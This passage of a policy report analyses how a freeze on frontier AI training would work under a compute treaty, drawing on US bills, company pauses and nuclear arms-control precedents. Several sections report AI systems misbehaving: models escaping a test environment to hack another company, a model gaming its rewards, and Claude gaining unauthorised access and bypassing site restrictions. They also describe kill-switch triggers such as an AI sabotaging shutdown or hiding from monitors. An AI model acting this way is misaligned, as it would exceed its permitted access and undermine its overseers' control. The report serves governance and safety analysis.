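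Two bills before Congress would create more direct powers. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, fits a training freeze more closely because it covers the development and internal use of a model as well as its release. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page listed it in September as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

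An order under the bill takes effect as soon as the government serves it on the developer. Courts may not review a provisional order until a final one follows, except on constitutional claims, and a lawsuit against the final order does not automatically pause it. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10 million per day, and a person who wilfully breaks an order can go to prison for up to ten years. The prison term may matter more than the fine. Renting 200,000 chips at an assumed $2 per chip per hour costs $9.6 million a day, so a developer willing to pay for a run of that size could perhaps afford the fine as well.

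However, the bill's trigger does not fit a verification failure. The Secretary must find an imminent catastrophic risk, which the bill ties to outcomes such as a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The order must also name the developer and the model. A failure of attestation gives the government no evidence that any particular model is dangerous.

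The other bill is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. It followed an incident in which OpenAI's models hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), a news report on Lieu's website. A supporter quoted by Lieu's office argued that no law guarantees that developers can shut down their most powerful systems when something goes wrong.

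The AI Kill Switch Act would require large AI companies to maintain that ability, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it after a "covered incident". These incidents include a system sabotaging its own shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitor, or unintentionally causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. Disobeying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day.

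Those deadlines are short enough for a standstill, and the principle that an appeal does not pause the order would suit one too. The bill also requires the company to preserve the model and its operating records, which inspectors would want in any later dispute. But it covers companies that offer their AI to outside customers, and the actions it lists concern running a model and giving people access to it, with no mention of training runs. Forged chip reports would count as a covered incident only if the AI system itself had used them to hide from a monitor.

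The leaked Anthropic bill would make a rapid stop harder. On 16 October 2026, Politico published the confidential draft, which the company had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the government could block a model's release or use only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on about the same scale as in the FRONTIER Act. The risk would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

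*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft does not tell the court to weigh the harm from not blocking the model.

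There is a reasonable argument for involving a court. Hashim attributes the draft to a company that a "capricious executive branch" had targeted, and the June order shows how much a single official can damage a company's business with little explanation. For a standstill, though, it matters whether the court rules before or after the order takes effect. Under the draft, evaluators would have up to 72 hours to report an imminent risk to Commerce. If A could cross the limit in 5.8 days and evaluators used all 72 hours, Commerce and the court would have less than three days to prepare, hear and decide the case. The FRONTIER Act sets the same 72-hour limit for evaluators, but the Secretary could then issue a provisional order the same day, with court review later.

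Anthropic has said it will revise the draft's wording on overriding state laws. Hashim reports that the company suggested future proposals would address some of the other complaints, but it has not published a commitment to change the court test.

Companies can also stop voluntarily. In August 2026 OpenAI halted some internal activities involving its unreleased Astra model because it could not rule out that the model was able to attack well-defended computer systems on its own. The same month, according to the report on Lieu's website, the European Union gained powers to inspect models due for release there and to restrict their access to its market. Neither would reassure a rival state much, because a company that stops voluntarily can resume when it likes, and a laboratory banned from selling a model can still train one for its own use.

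To honour a standstill clause, the United States would need a law that makes a failed verification layer sufficient grounds for an order and covers training runs in progress. If Congress had already passed the FRONTIER Act, the new law would also need to address that act's exclusivity rule. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the bill's emergency orders as the only way any federal actor could restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Under the bill, another law could authorise a stop on that ground only if it expressly referred to the emergency-order section. An order based purely on broken verification might fall outside the rule, but a company's lawyers would argue that catastrophic risk was the real reason for the freeze. Congress could settle the point by adding one sentence to the implementing law that refers to the emergency-order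 section, provided it did so before the freeze began.

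## What is frozen and what may continue

A standstill clause has to list what it stops. The main candidates are training runs, the chips and buildings that support them, research on algorithms, and serving existing models to users. These differ in how much danger a stop removes and how easily the work can restart. As before, figures for states A and B and rules without a named source are illustrations.

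### Training runs and saved states

A freeze on new large runs is easy to obey, because the developer simply doesn't start the job. But it removes little risk during a short repair. State A would need 58 days to complete a forbidden run on a tenth of its chips, so it could not start and finish one during a 30-day repair.

Runs in progress matter more because some may be only days from crossing the limit. Exempting them, as regulations often do for projects already under way, would protect the runs closest to the limit.

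To stop a run without losing it, the operator saves a checkpoint. This is a set of files that records the model's parameters, the running averages that the training method uses to adjust them, and the position in the training data. In a common set-up, a checkpoint takes about 12 bytes per parameter, or 24 terabytes for a model with 2 trillion parameters. Developers already save checkpoints throughout long runs because chips fail. To resume, the operator loads the files back onto the chips.

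Developers also go back to old checkpoints on purpose. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model, which had begun to game its rewards, and resumed from a point before it learned to do so (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

The drawback of a checkpoint is that people can copy it. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that ordinary training leaves many copies of a model on many chips, and that nobody has a way to prove that a developer deleted them all. A state could therefore halt its declared run and continue a copy on hidden chips. The operator could deposit a digital fingerprint of the last checkpoint, which would later show that the declared run resumed from that checkpoint but would reveal nothing about a secret copy.

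The freeze must also exempt work below some threshold, or it would stop every university laboratory. A threshold measured in FLOP fails when attestation has failed, since a developer can chain small runs together unnoticed. A cap on cluster size is more robust. A cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents can perform at most 5.2 × 10^24 operations in 60 days, about half a per cent of the limit, however the developer divides up the work. The cap works only if clusters do not pool their results.

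### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning (RL) is the later stage of training, in which software scores a model's attempts at set tasks. A clause limited to pre-training, the first stage, would leave RL out. Scher and colleagues avoid this gap by defining a training run as any process that optimises a model's parameters, including RL and fine-tuning.

The proposed agreement also sets a lower limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training of models that existed before it. This is a tenth of the limit for new models, and 1,000 H100-equivalents would reach it in about 28 hours. The lower limit makes sense because these models are already capable. A freeze that exempted reinforcement learning would let a cheating state improve its models with little compute.

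RL can also do harm before training is finished, because the model may run code and use tools while it learns. OpenAI considered its frontier RL runs among its highest-risk work for this reason, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

Developers can resume a reinforcement learning run from a checkpoint as easily as any other training run. However, it is harder for outsiders to confirm that the run has stopped, because much of its computation consists of generating attempts at tasks, which looks like answering users.

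### Chips, factories and buildings

A freeze on installation leaves delivered chips in sealed crates, and operators can reverse it in days or weeks. It becomes more valuable the longer it lasts. If A normally installs 100,000 H100-equivalents a month, then without a freeze, 60 days of installation would shorten a run on a tenth of its chips from 58 days to 53, and a year would shorten it to 36.

Chips in service also break, so the clause should allow one-for-one replacement. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a broken chip counts as working until the Technical Body certifies its destruction. The same rule would prevent a state from reporting working chips as broken and keeping both them and their replacements.

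Halting chip production takes effect more slowly and is harder to reverse. A wafer of advanced chips typically spends about three months in the factory, and a sudden stop can ruin unfinished wafers. Chips begun after day 0 would not leave the factory during a 60-day freeze, so halting their production would remove almost no risk.

The exception is a failure of chip tracking. Barnett classifies the subversion of chip monitoring as reversible, but losing track of chips as difficult to reverse. Inspectors can still find the chips after an attestation flaw, but they may never find a chip that disappears between the factory and the data centre. The draft would halt production. A milder rule would let the factory finish its wafers and store the chips under seal until tracking works again.

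Construction is the weakest candidate for a freeze. A data centre without chips has no computing capacity, and restarting work can take months once contractors have moved to other jobs. If verification can be repaired within a few weeks, the parties could let construction continue and forbid only the connection of new halls to power. In a longer freeze, B might object if A kept building, because A would end the freeze with finished halls ready for chips.

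### Serving existing models

An operator can stop serving a model in minutes and restart it within hours, but businesses and public services that rely on it would suffer in the meantime. Barnett, like Scher and colleagues, would let operators keep serving existing models, because these are not catastrophically dangerous and a ban would make restraint politically harder.

That argument gets weaker as models improve. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its Astra model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The company also judged its safeguards sufficient for release (*Path to Astra*, 2026). It is debatable whether such a model is catastrophically dangerous in Barnett's sense. If so, a freeze on training alone would leave the danger in place. The parties would also have to monitor small clusters because,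 as Barnett notes, a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips can run on just a few.

A laboratory's use of its existing models for AI research deserves separate treatment, even if none of the models is dangerous in itself. Barnett warns that models capable of automating such research could drive rapid progress without any new training run. A reasonable compromise is to let operators keep serving outside customers with the models they offered on the baseline date, while restricting large-scale internal use for research. That restriction would be difficult to enforce, because a researcher's request looks much like any other.

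### Algorithms keep improving

Freezing chips does not freeze algorithms. Researchers can still read, think and run small experiments, and what they learn reduces the computation needed for a given capability. If that requirement falls by a factor *g* each year, then after *T* days a run of *C* operations can produce a model that would have needed

*C* × *g*^(*T*/365)

operations at the start of the freeze.

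Estimates of *g* vary widely. Scher and colleagues use a factor of 3, based on 2024 research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6, also from a 2024 study. Barnett's survey of more recent work puts the range at 3 to 60. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds a median of about 10 by comparing models that matched earlier ones with less computation. Its individual results range from 2 to 400, and the paper's authors call this method quite unreliable. Ten is therefore a convenient middle value, with a large margin of error either way.

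| Length of freeze | *g* = 3 | *g* = 10 | *g* = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 60 days | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 2.0 times |
| 180 days | 1.7 times | 3.1 times | 7.5 times |
| 1 year | 3 times | 10 times | 60 times |

If *g* is 10, a lawful training run just under 10^27 FLOP after a 60-day freeze could match a run of about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP from before the freeze. A secret project would also benefit. Using a tenth of its chips, A could train a model equivalent to one trained with 10^27 FLOP before the freeze in about 40 days instead of 58.

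These figures assume that research continues at its usual pace, but a freeze on large runs might slow it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the gains depend heavily on scale. An earlier study estimated a 22,000-fold improvement over ten years, but for models trained with only 10^16 FLOP the improvement could be as little as 20-fold. Researchers confined to small clusters may therefore struggle to tell which methods would work in a large run. They could still collect promising ideas and test them as soon as the freeze ended.

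Progress is also uneven. In the same study, the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which most current language models use, accounted for 72 per cent of the measured gains on a logarithmic scale. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the required operations by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of average progress. Most 60-day freezes would not coincide with such a jump, but if one did, the FLOP limit could become badly outdated.

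The parties could also stop research. Article VIII of Scher and colleagues' draft restricts work on better general-purpose training methods, on training spread over many sites, and on more efficient AI chips. It does not restrict research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis. Researchers could resume work when the ban ended, but no one can undo a discovery made before the ban, and Barnett rates continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse.

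Barnett thinks some limits on research would be necessary for governments to restrain AI for more than a few months. For a 60-day repair, interviewing researchers and reviewing their work seems out of proportion to a gain of perhaps 1.5 times. Lowering the training limit when work resumes would be simpler. In the example, a new limit of about 6.8 × 10^26 FLOP would cancel the gain at *g* = 10.

### Choosing a baseline date

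A freeze that preserves whatever exists on the day it begins gives each state a reason to expand before that day. Suppose someone finds the attestation flaw on day 0, the parties agree to freeze on day 10, and A rushes 150,000 chips into service in between. If the baseline is day 10, A can keep those chips running.

Setting the freeze at an earlier date removes the reward. Scher and colleagues' draft requires each party to give the Technical Body a register of its clusters, including locations, quantities and, where available, serial numbers, and to update it at least every 90 days. A standstill clause could use the last register submitted before the failure as its baseline. If A's register from 40 days before day 0 lists 2,000,000 H100-equivalents, A would have to switch off any chips beyond that number, including the 150,000, until verification is repaired.

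This rule also applies to legitimate growth during the 40 days, so it needs an exception for chips whose installation inspectors had confirmed before day 0. It also doesn't stop a state from expanding well in advance. Barnett warns that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips. Averaging the last four registers would reduce the benefit of a late build-up, but it would penalise the faster-growing state, which might well be B as it tries to catch up.

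At least one arms control freeze began after the agreement was signed. The interim agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed on 26 May 1972 barred them from starting new fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles after 1 July, and allowed work to continue on launchers already under construction. Neither side could have started many silos unnoticed in those five weeks, but a great many AI chips could be installed in that time.

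Training runs need their own baseline, which is harder to set when a signature has been forged. The safe method is to take the last total both sides still trust and add the most computation the chips could have done since. Suppose a run on 200,000 chips had a trusted total of 5 × 10^26 FLOP ten days before day 0. Those chips could have added 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP, so the run's baseline is 6.7 × 10^26. If the last trusted total were 60 days old, the baseline would exceed the limit.

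### Matching the freeze to the failed layer

A freeze needs to cover only what the failed verification layer used to check. A and B could agree in advance on the following scope.

| Failed layer | What the parties can no longer establish | What stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware attestation | How many operations a run has used, and whether it continues an earlier one | Large training runs, new or in progress, including RL | Serving, jobs on small clusters, installation up to the baseline, building |
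| Metering and cameras | Whether signed reports fit the power and traffic, and whether anyone has moved equipment | Moving, rewiring and installing chips | Runs with valid attestation, serving, building |
| On-site inspection | Whether the declared chips are all present and no others have arrived | Moving and installing chips, with new ones kept under seal | Runs with valid attestation, serving, building |
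| Attestation and metering together | What any chip is doing between inspections | All training, and serving at sites without resident inspectors | Serving at a few sites with resident inspectors, building |

The second and third rows allow training to continue because attestation still works. That is reasonable if the layers fail independently. But an attacker might have disabled the cameras to tamper with the chips, which would make the signed reports suspect too, so the parties should use the last row until they have ruled that out.

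### OpenAI's pause in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI then had to decide which parts of its own work to stop, and it published much of what it decided.

OpenAI first paused the use of frontier models on its research clusters in any run that could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It restored more restricted code execution fairly quickly, then reviewed workloads one by one to decide which could resume. It also stopped RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while engineers strengthened the research environments and extended monitoring.

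A further halt in August covered work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Astra had not been involved in the July incident.

OpenAI kept its largest planned RL run on hold and used smaller runs to test its safeguards and study how the models behaved. On 18 August a significant number of workloads were still waiting to move to more secure systems, and safety and alignment work had priority. Other research and work on customer products continued, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. Forlini described the episode as the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety.

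The large run restarted on 28 August, but four days later OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. The company did not say when the hold on the large run began, so outsiders cannot work out how long it lasted.

One condition for resuming work was more monitoring. Automated detectors inspect a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more thorough systems, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary and staff cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

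OpenAI puts the overhead at roughly 20 per cent of the inference compute being monitored, where inference means running a model rather than training it. The overhead is a smaller share of the company's total computing. For example, if monitored inference took up 30 per cent of a cluster, the overhead would equal 6 per cent of that cluster.

A, B and their inspectors could copy the practice of resuming one workload at a time. Once engineers had repaired attestation at one data centre, runs there could restart while runs elsewhere waited. But OpenAI could stop a large run and continue small ones because it knew what its own chips were doing. B can't see what A's chips are doing, so a treaty has to set cruder limits, such as a cap on cluster size.

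### Anthropic's partial stops

Anthropic has stopped narrower parts of its work, and one case resembles a strict standstill. In April 2026 it froze all changes to its production RL environments (the tasks and scoring rules it uses in training) for about a month. The company had been adding environments faster than it could check them, and some rewarded cheating. During the freeze it flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use and reinstated them only after repair.

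After incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests, Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning (RL) environments for several weeks. Anthropic reported that most RL had resumed by 31 August, but some environments remained paused pending manual review or a better detector.

In October, Anthropic found a different set of problems, including that Claude had submitted sensitive forms on real websites and worked around restrictions on access to data. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact as minimal. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company responded by suspending live internet access for its internal evaluations. Evaluations that do not need the live web can continue under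 such a rule, so it is much less disruptive than halting all testing.

### Why a company's pause is different

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped work because their models had done something dangerous or might do so. In the A and B case, a loss of information triggers the freeze, which would apply even if every model were behaving well. The companies also chose the scope of their pauses without having to convince a rival.

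Their rivals had no duty to stop. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) recalls that Anthropic had committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. Anthropic rolled back that commitment in February 2026, and part of its explanation concerned what happens if only one developer pauses. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) noted in September that OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing or pausing some work, but neither was stopping.

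OpenAI and Anthropic have both called for broader coordination. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters it was important to start building tools to coordinate pacing across laboratories and countries, according to Forlini. Anthropic distinguishes a company's own decisions to put safety before speed from field-wide coordination, which it thinks outsiders should be able to verify.

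A treaty freeze would bind competitors in both states, so a company that stopped would have less reason to fear falling behind, but it could no longer decide for itself when to restart. OpenAI could resume its largest run when its own staff were satisfied with the safeguards, whereas a laboratory in State A might finish every repair on its own site and still have to wait for a repair in State B.

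## Checking a freeze with the verification that remains

During a freeze, State A and State B each need to know that the other's laboratories have stopped, even though part of their verification system is broken. Weaker methods may be enough because a complete stop can be easier to check than a limit, but this depends on what the parties stop. The figures for A and B are again illustrative.

### A stop compared with a limit

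Electricity use shows how much easier it can be to check a complete stop than a freeze that lets data centres keep serving users. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, or roughly 1.4 kilowatts with its share of the server, network and cooling, so a forbidden run on a tenth of A's chips would draw about 280 megawatts. If all of A's data centres were shut down, anyone with a working meter would see that load. If they were serving users at full load, they would draw about 2.8 gigawatts, and demand could easily swing by 10 per cent between day and night. A could then schedule the run for the quiet hours, when it would only bring electricity use back up to about the normal daytime level.

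Even a complete stop should explicitly require operators to cut power to their chips, because total power use alone doesn't distinguish idle chips from a smaller number of working ones. An idle H100 draws very roughly a tenth of its maximum power, so A's two million chips would use about as much electricity if all were idle as if 200,000 were training and the rest were off.

### What each method can show

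| Method | Chips powered off | Training paused, serving continues | Installation halted | Construction halted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power meters | Whether any metered chips are working | Total load, but not its purpose | Extra load once new chips run | Little |
| Heat sensors | Whether a hidden power supply is in use | The same total as the meters | Extra heat once new chips run | Nothing |
| Network meters | Whether chips are exchanging data | Traffic patterns typical of training | New connections | Nothing |
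| Seals | Whether anyone has reconnected the power | Whether anyone has rejoined separated groups of chips | Whether anyone has opened the crates | Whether anyone has connected a new hall |
| Cameras | Tampering and removals | Recabling | Deliveries and unpacking | Work within view |
| Inspectors | Whether the declared chips are present and off | Cabling and equipment, but not past computation | Counts and serial numbers | Progress indoors |
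| Satellites | Whether a large site's cooling has stopped | Almost nothing | Large deliveries at most | New buildings, substations and cooling plant |

**Powered-off chips** are the easiest to check. Nearly all the electricity that enters a data centre leaves it as heat, so the temperature and flow of the cooling water indicate power use even if someone has run a cable around the meter. Inspectors can seal the circuit breakers, including those on backup generators. The main gap is that a meter can't show whether the powered-off chips are still in the building. Someone has to seal the racks and check serial numbers, or A could move the chips to a building that B does not know about.

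**Paused training with serving still running** is much harder to verify. Large training runs constantly exchange results between chips, which produces regular pulses in network traffic and power use, while serving is more irregular. But an operator can smooth out the pulses with dummy work, and reinforcement learning already resembles serving. The operator could also quickly move a saved run onto the serving chips, since a 24-terabyte checkpoint takes about half an hour to transfer at 100 gigabits a second.

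Baker and colleagues describe a way of accounting for such work. The operator declares what the chips did, and checkers rerun samples of it on a separate cluster that both sides trust. They then compare the computation the declared work required with the total that physical sensors recorded. The comparison depends on knowing how efficiently the work could have run, which researchers cannot yet estimate reliably. If an operator declares that a service needs 100,000 chips, and better software could run it on 70,000, the operator can use the other 30,000 for something else.

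A cruder method is to unplug the fast links between groups of chips and seal the sockets. Like the bandwidth limits in Scher and colleagues' draft, this hinders large training runs far more than serving models, but the difference shrinks as developers learn to train over slow connections.

Checking **halted installation** depends on seals and inspectors. Meters detect a new chip only once it is running, and satellites are little help because a server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms and fits in a van. If the chips stay in sealed crates at a declared warehouse, inspectors can check them in one visit. A freeze does not help find chips that never reached the warehouse, so that task falls to the tracking system.

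**Halted construction** is the part of a freeze that satellites can check best, because a large data centre takes months to build and needs a substation and cooling plant outdoors. Satellites are less useful once the roof is on, or if the builders are converting an old factory. But construction is the least valuable thing to freeze during a short repair, so good evidence that it has stopped gives B little protection.

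### Avoiding a shared flaw

None of these methods helps if it depends on the part that failed. After an attestation flaw, B shouldn't accept a signed statement from A's chips that they are idle, or the chips' own readings of their power use or temperature, because anyone who can forge the statement may be able to forge the readings too.

Separate devices can share the flaw too. A meter might sign its readings with the same security component as the chips, or a camera might store its keys in a product from the same supplier. If two layers each miss a violation 10 per cent of the time and fail independently, both miss it 1 per cent of the time. If one stolen key defeats both, the figure is close to 10 per cent, about the same as with one layer.

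A and B could prepare by listing who made each device, what software it runs and whose keys it uses. When a component failed, they would treat every device containing it as failed until someone had tested that device. Simple equipment is useful here because inspectors can clamp their own meter around a power cable, and a numbered metal seal has no software to attack.

To use the rerun method, checkers need a trustworthy record of what the chips did, which attestation would normally supply. Without attestation, the record would have to come from network taps, which copy the data passing between chips. If that data is encrypted with keys that the faulty chips control, the taps may not provide a reliable record either.

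### A and B without attestation

Suppose A uses 800,000 of its chips for training and 1,200,000 to serve users. At the start of the freeze, operators cut the power to the training chips, and inspectors seal the breakers. Meters and cooling sensors can confirm that the chips are off without using data from the chips themselves.

That leaves the 1,200,000 chips still in use. A could secretly train on any of them whose activity the remaining verification layers cannot account for. The crossing-time formula gives the time those chips would need to reach the limit, starting either from zero or from a saved run.

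| Serving chips that B cannot account for | New run reaches 10^27 FLOP | Saved run at 8 × 10^26 reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| 120,000 (10 per cent) | 96 days | 19 days |
| 60,000 (5 per cent) | 193 days | 39 days |
| 36,000 (3 per cent) | 322 days | 64 days |
| 12,000 (1 per cent) | 965 days | 193 days |

If the gap is 5 per cent, the parties can use the remaining layers to check a 30-day freeze but not a 60-day one, because A could finish the saved run on day 39. For a longer freeze, A would have to close some of its serving sites, or the parties would need better accounting or temporary extra inspections.

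B has half as many chips as A, so the same percentage gap hides half as many and doubles every period in the table. With identical meters, A therefore has more assurance about B than B has about A.

Undeclared sites are a separate danger. With 40,000 hidden chips, A could finish the saved run in 58 days while drawing about 56 megawatts, no more than some factories use. Seals and meters at declared sites would not detect this. The danger existed before the flaw because attestation covered only declared chips, but a secret site gives a larger advantage when everyone else has stopped.

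### How mature the methods are

Baker and colleagues' 2025 survey is a useful guide to which of these methods would work today. It rates chip-based security as the most revealing method in the long run but notes unsolved technical problems. If insecure chips had to be replaced, a repair would take years instead of weeks.

Engineers could fit network taps and physical sensors to existing chips. They would still have to design or find suitable devices, build tamper-proof enclosures, and write software that can confirm a cluster did only what its operator declared. The most capable taps would need redesigned hardware next to the chips. Both methods also need the small trusted clusters, which the two states would have to secure together.

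Methods that rely on people are closer to ready. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Interviews fail if staff can lie convincingly. Intelligence agencies can work without the other state's consent, though third parties have difficulty checking their findings. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a less robust supplement to all these methods.

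Checking a freeze in the near future would therefore depend mainly on inspectors, simple meters and informants. They could confirm with some confidence that a site is shut down, but would find it much harder to show that a busy site is only serving users.

Refusal to cooperate is itself evidence. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat obstruction as a breach and presume that it conceals a violation, as nuclear non-proliferation practice does. Under such terms, B would not have to prove what a locked hall contained.

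### The nuclear freeze debate

In the early 1980s, a popular campaign called on the United States and the Soviet Union to freeze the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons, and Americans argued over whether a stop would be easier to check than a limit. The National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze* sets out the arguments of both sides.

Supporters said that a total ban would remove disputes about quotas and definitions, because any sign of production would point to a possible violation. The separate bans would also reinforce each other, because a new missile needs warheads, support equipment, trained crews and a chain of command, and each gives an intelligence agency another chance to notice it. However, if the two countries went on making short-range nuclear weapons, the whole production chain would stay in operation and checking would be much harder. Continuing to serve AI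 models during a freeze creates the same difficulty.

The Reagan administration replied that nobody could verify such a freeze. It expected that even very intrusive inspections would give low confidence in compliance with a ban on making warheads. It also argued that the United States, as an open society, would keep to the freeze, but doubts about Soviet compliance would remain.

Some analysts who had supported earlier arms control treaties shared part of this concern. They worried most about small weapons and "dual-capable" systems, such as aircraft that could carry either nuclear or conventional bombs. They thought adequate inspections would be too intrusive for either government to accept and would take years to negotiate. AI chips are similarly dual-capable, since the same chip can be used to train a model or to serve users.

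The two sides also disagreed about how much certainty was enough. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*, the administration replaced the 1970s standard of "adequate" verification with a stricter standard of "effective" verification, which emphasised on-site inspection. *Freeze verification*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, objected that the administration had not specified which parts of a freeze were unverifiable or whether they threatened national security.

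The Federation of American Scientists' *Verification of a Freeze* (1982) argued that small violations, such as a few secret weapons, would hardly matter because each country could already devastate the other even after suffering a surprise attack. In a discussion published by the Federation (1983), one speaker conceded that international safeguards could miss one or a few secret warheads but thought they would detect cheating on any significant scale.

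This argument applies poorly to AI because a single forbidden training run might produce a model unlike any before it, whereas one more warhead changes little in an arsenal of more than 20,000. The argument works better for people who think the training limit is cautious.

A second argument in the 1982 report, that verification may deter cheating even when it cannot prove compliance, applies better to AI treaties. The report quotes Harold Brown, a former defence secretary, who observed that American analysts called any chance of detection below 50 per cent "low confidence". Brown thought a Soviet planner would probably see even a somewhat lower chance as prohibitively risky.

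The chance of detection also grows with the length of the violation. If the remaining layers have a 2 per cent chance of catching a violation each day, independently of other days, a forbidden run lasting 58 days has a 69 per cent chance of being caught. A saved run that needs only 12 more days has a 22 per cent chance. Deterrence is therefore weakest for runs that were already close to the limit when the freeze began.

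The two countries never agreed on a comprehensive freeze, so neither side could prove its case. The one partial test began in March 1982, when the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev announced a unilateral halt to the deployment of medium-range missiles in the European part of the Soviet Union. The Federation of American Scientists pointed out that the Reagan administration regularly published exact counts of launchers for the SS-20, a mobile missile that the halt covered. The administration was also confident enough to accuse the Soviets of breaking their own freeze by completing bases they had already begun. American intelligence could evidently check this freeze, at least in part, without inspectors. A freeze on AI training would be harder to check this way, because a training run can be moved between data centres as a file, while SS-20s needed bases.

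### New START without inspectors

New START gives better evidence about degraded verification because it lost its verification methods one after another. It limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. In its early years, it provided for 18 on-site inspections a year and hundreds of notifications, according to the Quincy Institute, a think tank.

The two governments agreed to halt inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic, and the inspections never resumed, though exchanges of data continued. In September 2022 Russia declared 1,549 warheads, one below the limit, according to the Arms Control Association. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the State Department concluded Russia was probably under the limit at the end of that year, and that any earlier excess was not militarily significant.

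On 28 February 2023, Russia notified the United States that it was suspending New START, and it stopped sending data and notifications the same day. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and withheld its own data in response. As of July 2023, the State Department had found no significant Russian activity above the treaty's limits. But it warned that its confidence "will diminish over time" without verification, according to Defence Blog's *U.S. State Dept says Russia has failed to create strategic imbalance*.

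The State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) covers the following year, 2024. The department had "high confidence" that Russia did not engage in large-scale activity above the treaty's limits, but found that Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of the year and may have exceeded it by a small number at times. The department could not certify that Russia was complying and called this a serious concern, although it did not find that Russia's noncompliance threatened American national security.

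The loss of data mattered because satellites can count silos, submarines and bombers, but not the warheads under a missile's nose cone, where there may be several. The treaty required each country to declare its totals twice a year. At a missile or submarine base, inspectors received a list of the warheads on every deployed missile, then chose one missile and counted for themselves. They could do this up to ten times a year, and the risk of being caught discouraged false declarations. The State Department says that even full verification would have left some uncertainty about the exact number of warheads.

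The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* attributes the finding of a possible excess to national technical means, a state's own tools for monitoring another remotely, such as satellites and signals intelligence. Critics doubted that these could support the finding. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025), an American think tank, asked how the United States could know the excess was "small" if it could no longer monitor compliance, and called the wording "gaslighting".

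The objection has some force, because the detailed evidence is classified. But observers can rule out a large violation even if they can't measure a small one. Loading hundreds of extra warheads means opening many missiles and bringing submarines into port over months, which gives observers many more chances to notice than adding ten would.

Russia's last declared total also left almost no room for error. An observer can confirm compliance only if the declared total plus the observer's uncertainty is within the limit. Russia declared 1,549 warheads against a limit of 1,550, so an uncertainty of two was already too much. A freeze on AI training can leave a much wider margin. If the largest permitted cluster has 1,000 chips and a dangerous run needs tens of thousands, B can tolerate a fairly large error at each site, though many small errors could still add up.

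New START's verification also failed under easier conditions than an AI agreement would face. The United States had 12 years of declarations to compare with later intelligence, and its confidence declined over years, whereas A's saved run could cross the limit within weeks.

*The Aftermath* also suggests "cooperative technical means" as a partial substitute for inspectors. States would arrange to monitor each other's missiles and bombers with government or commercial satellites. A and B could adapt this to data halls. B would name a hall and an hour, A would cut the hall's power, and B would watch by satellite as the cooling equipment lost heat. This would help confirm that A had shut down the hall B chose, but it would not show what the hall had been used for before.

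### Russia's offer to keep the limits

In September 2025, Vladimir Putin offered to observe New START's main limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. The offer included no verification. Donald Trump said it sounded like a good idea, but *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the United States had not formally replied when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. That day Trump called for a new treaty instead. The Kremlin's spokesman confirmed reports that negotiators in Abu Dhabi had discussed an informal six-month arrangement, but American officials did not.

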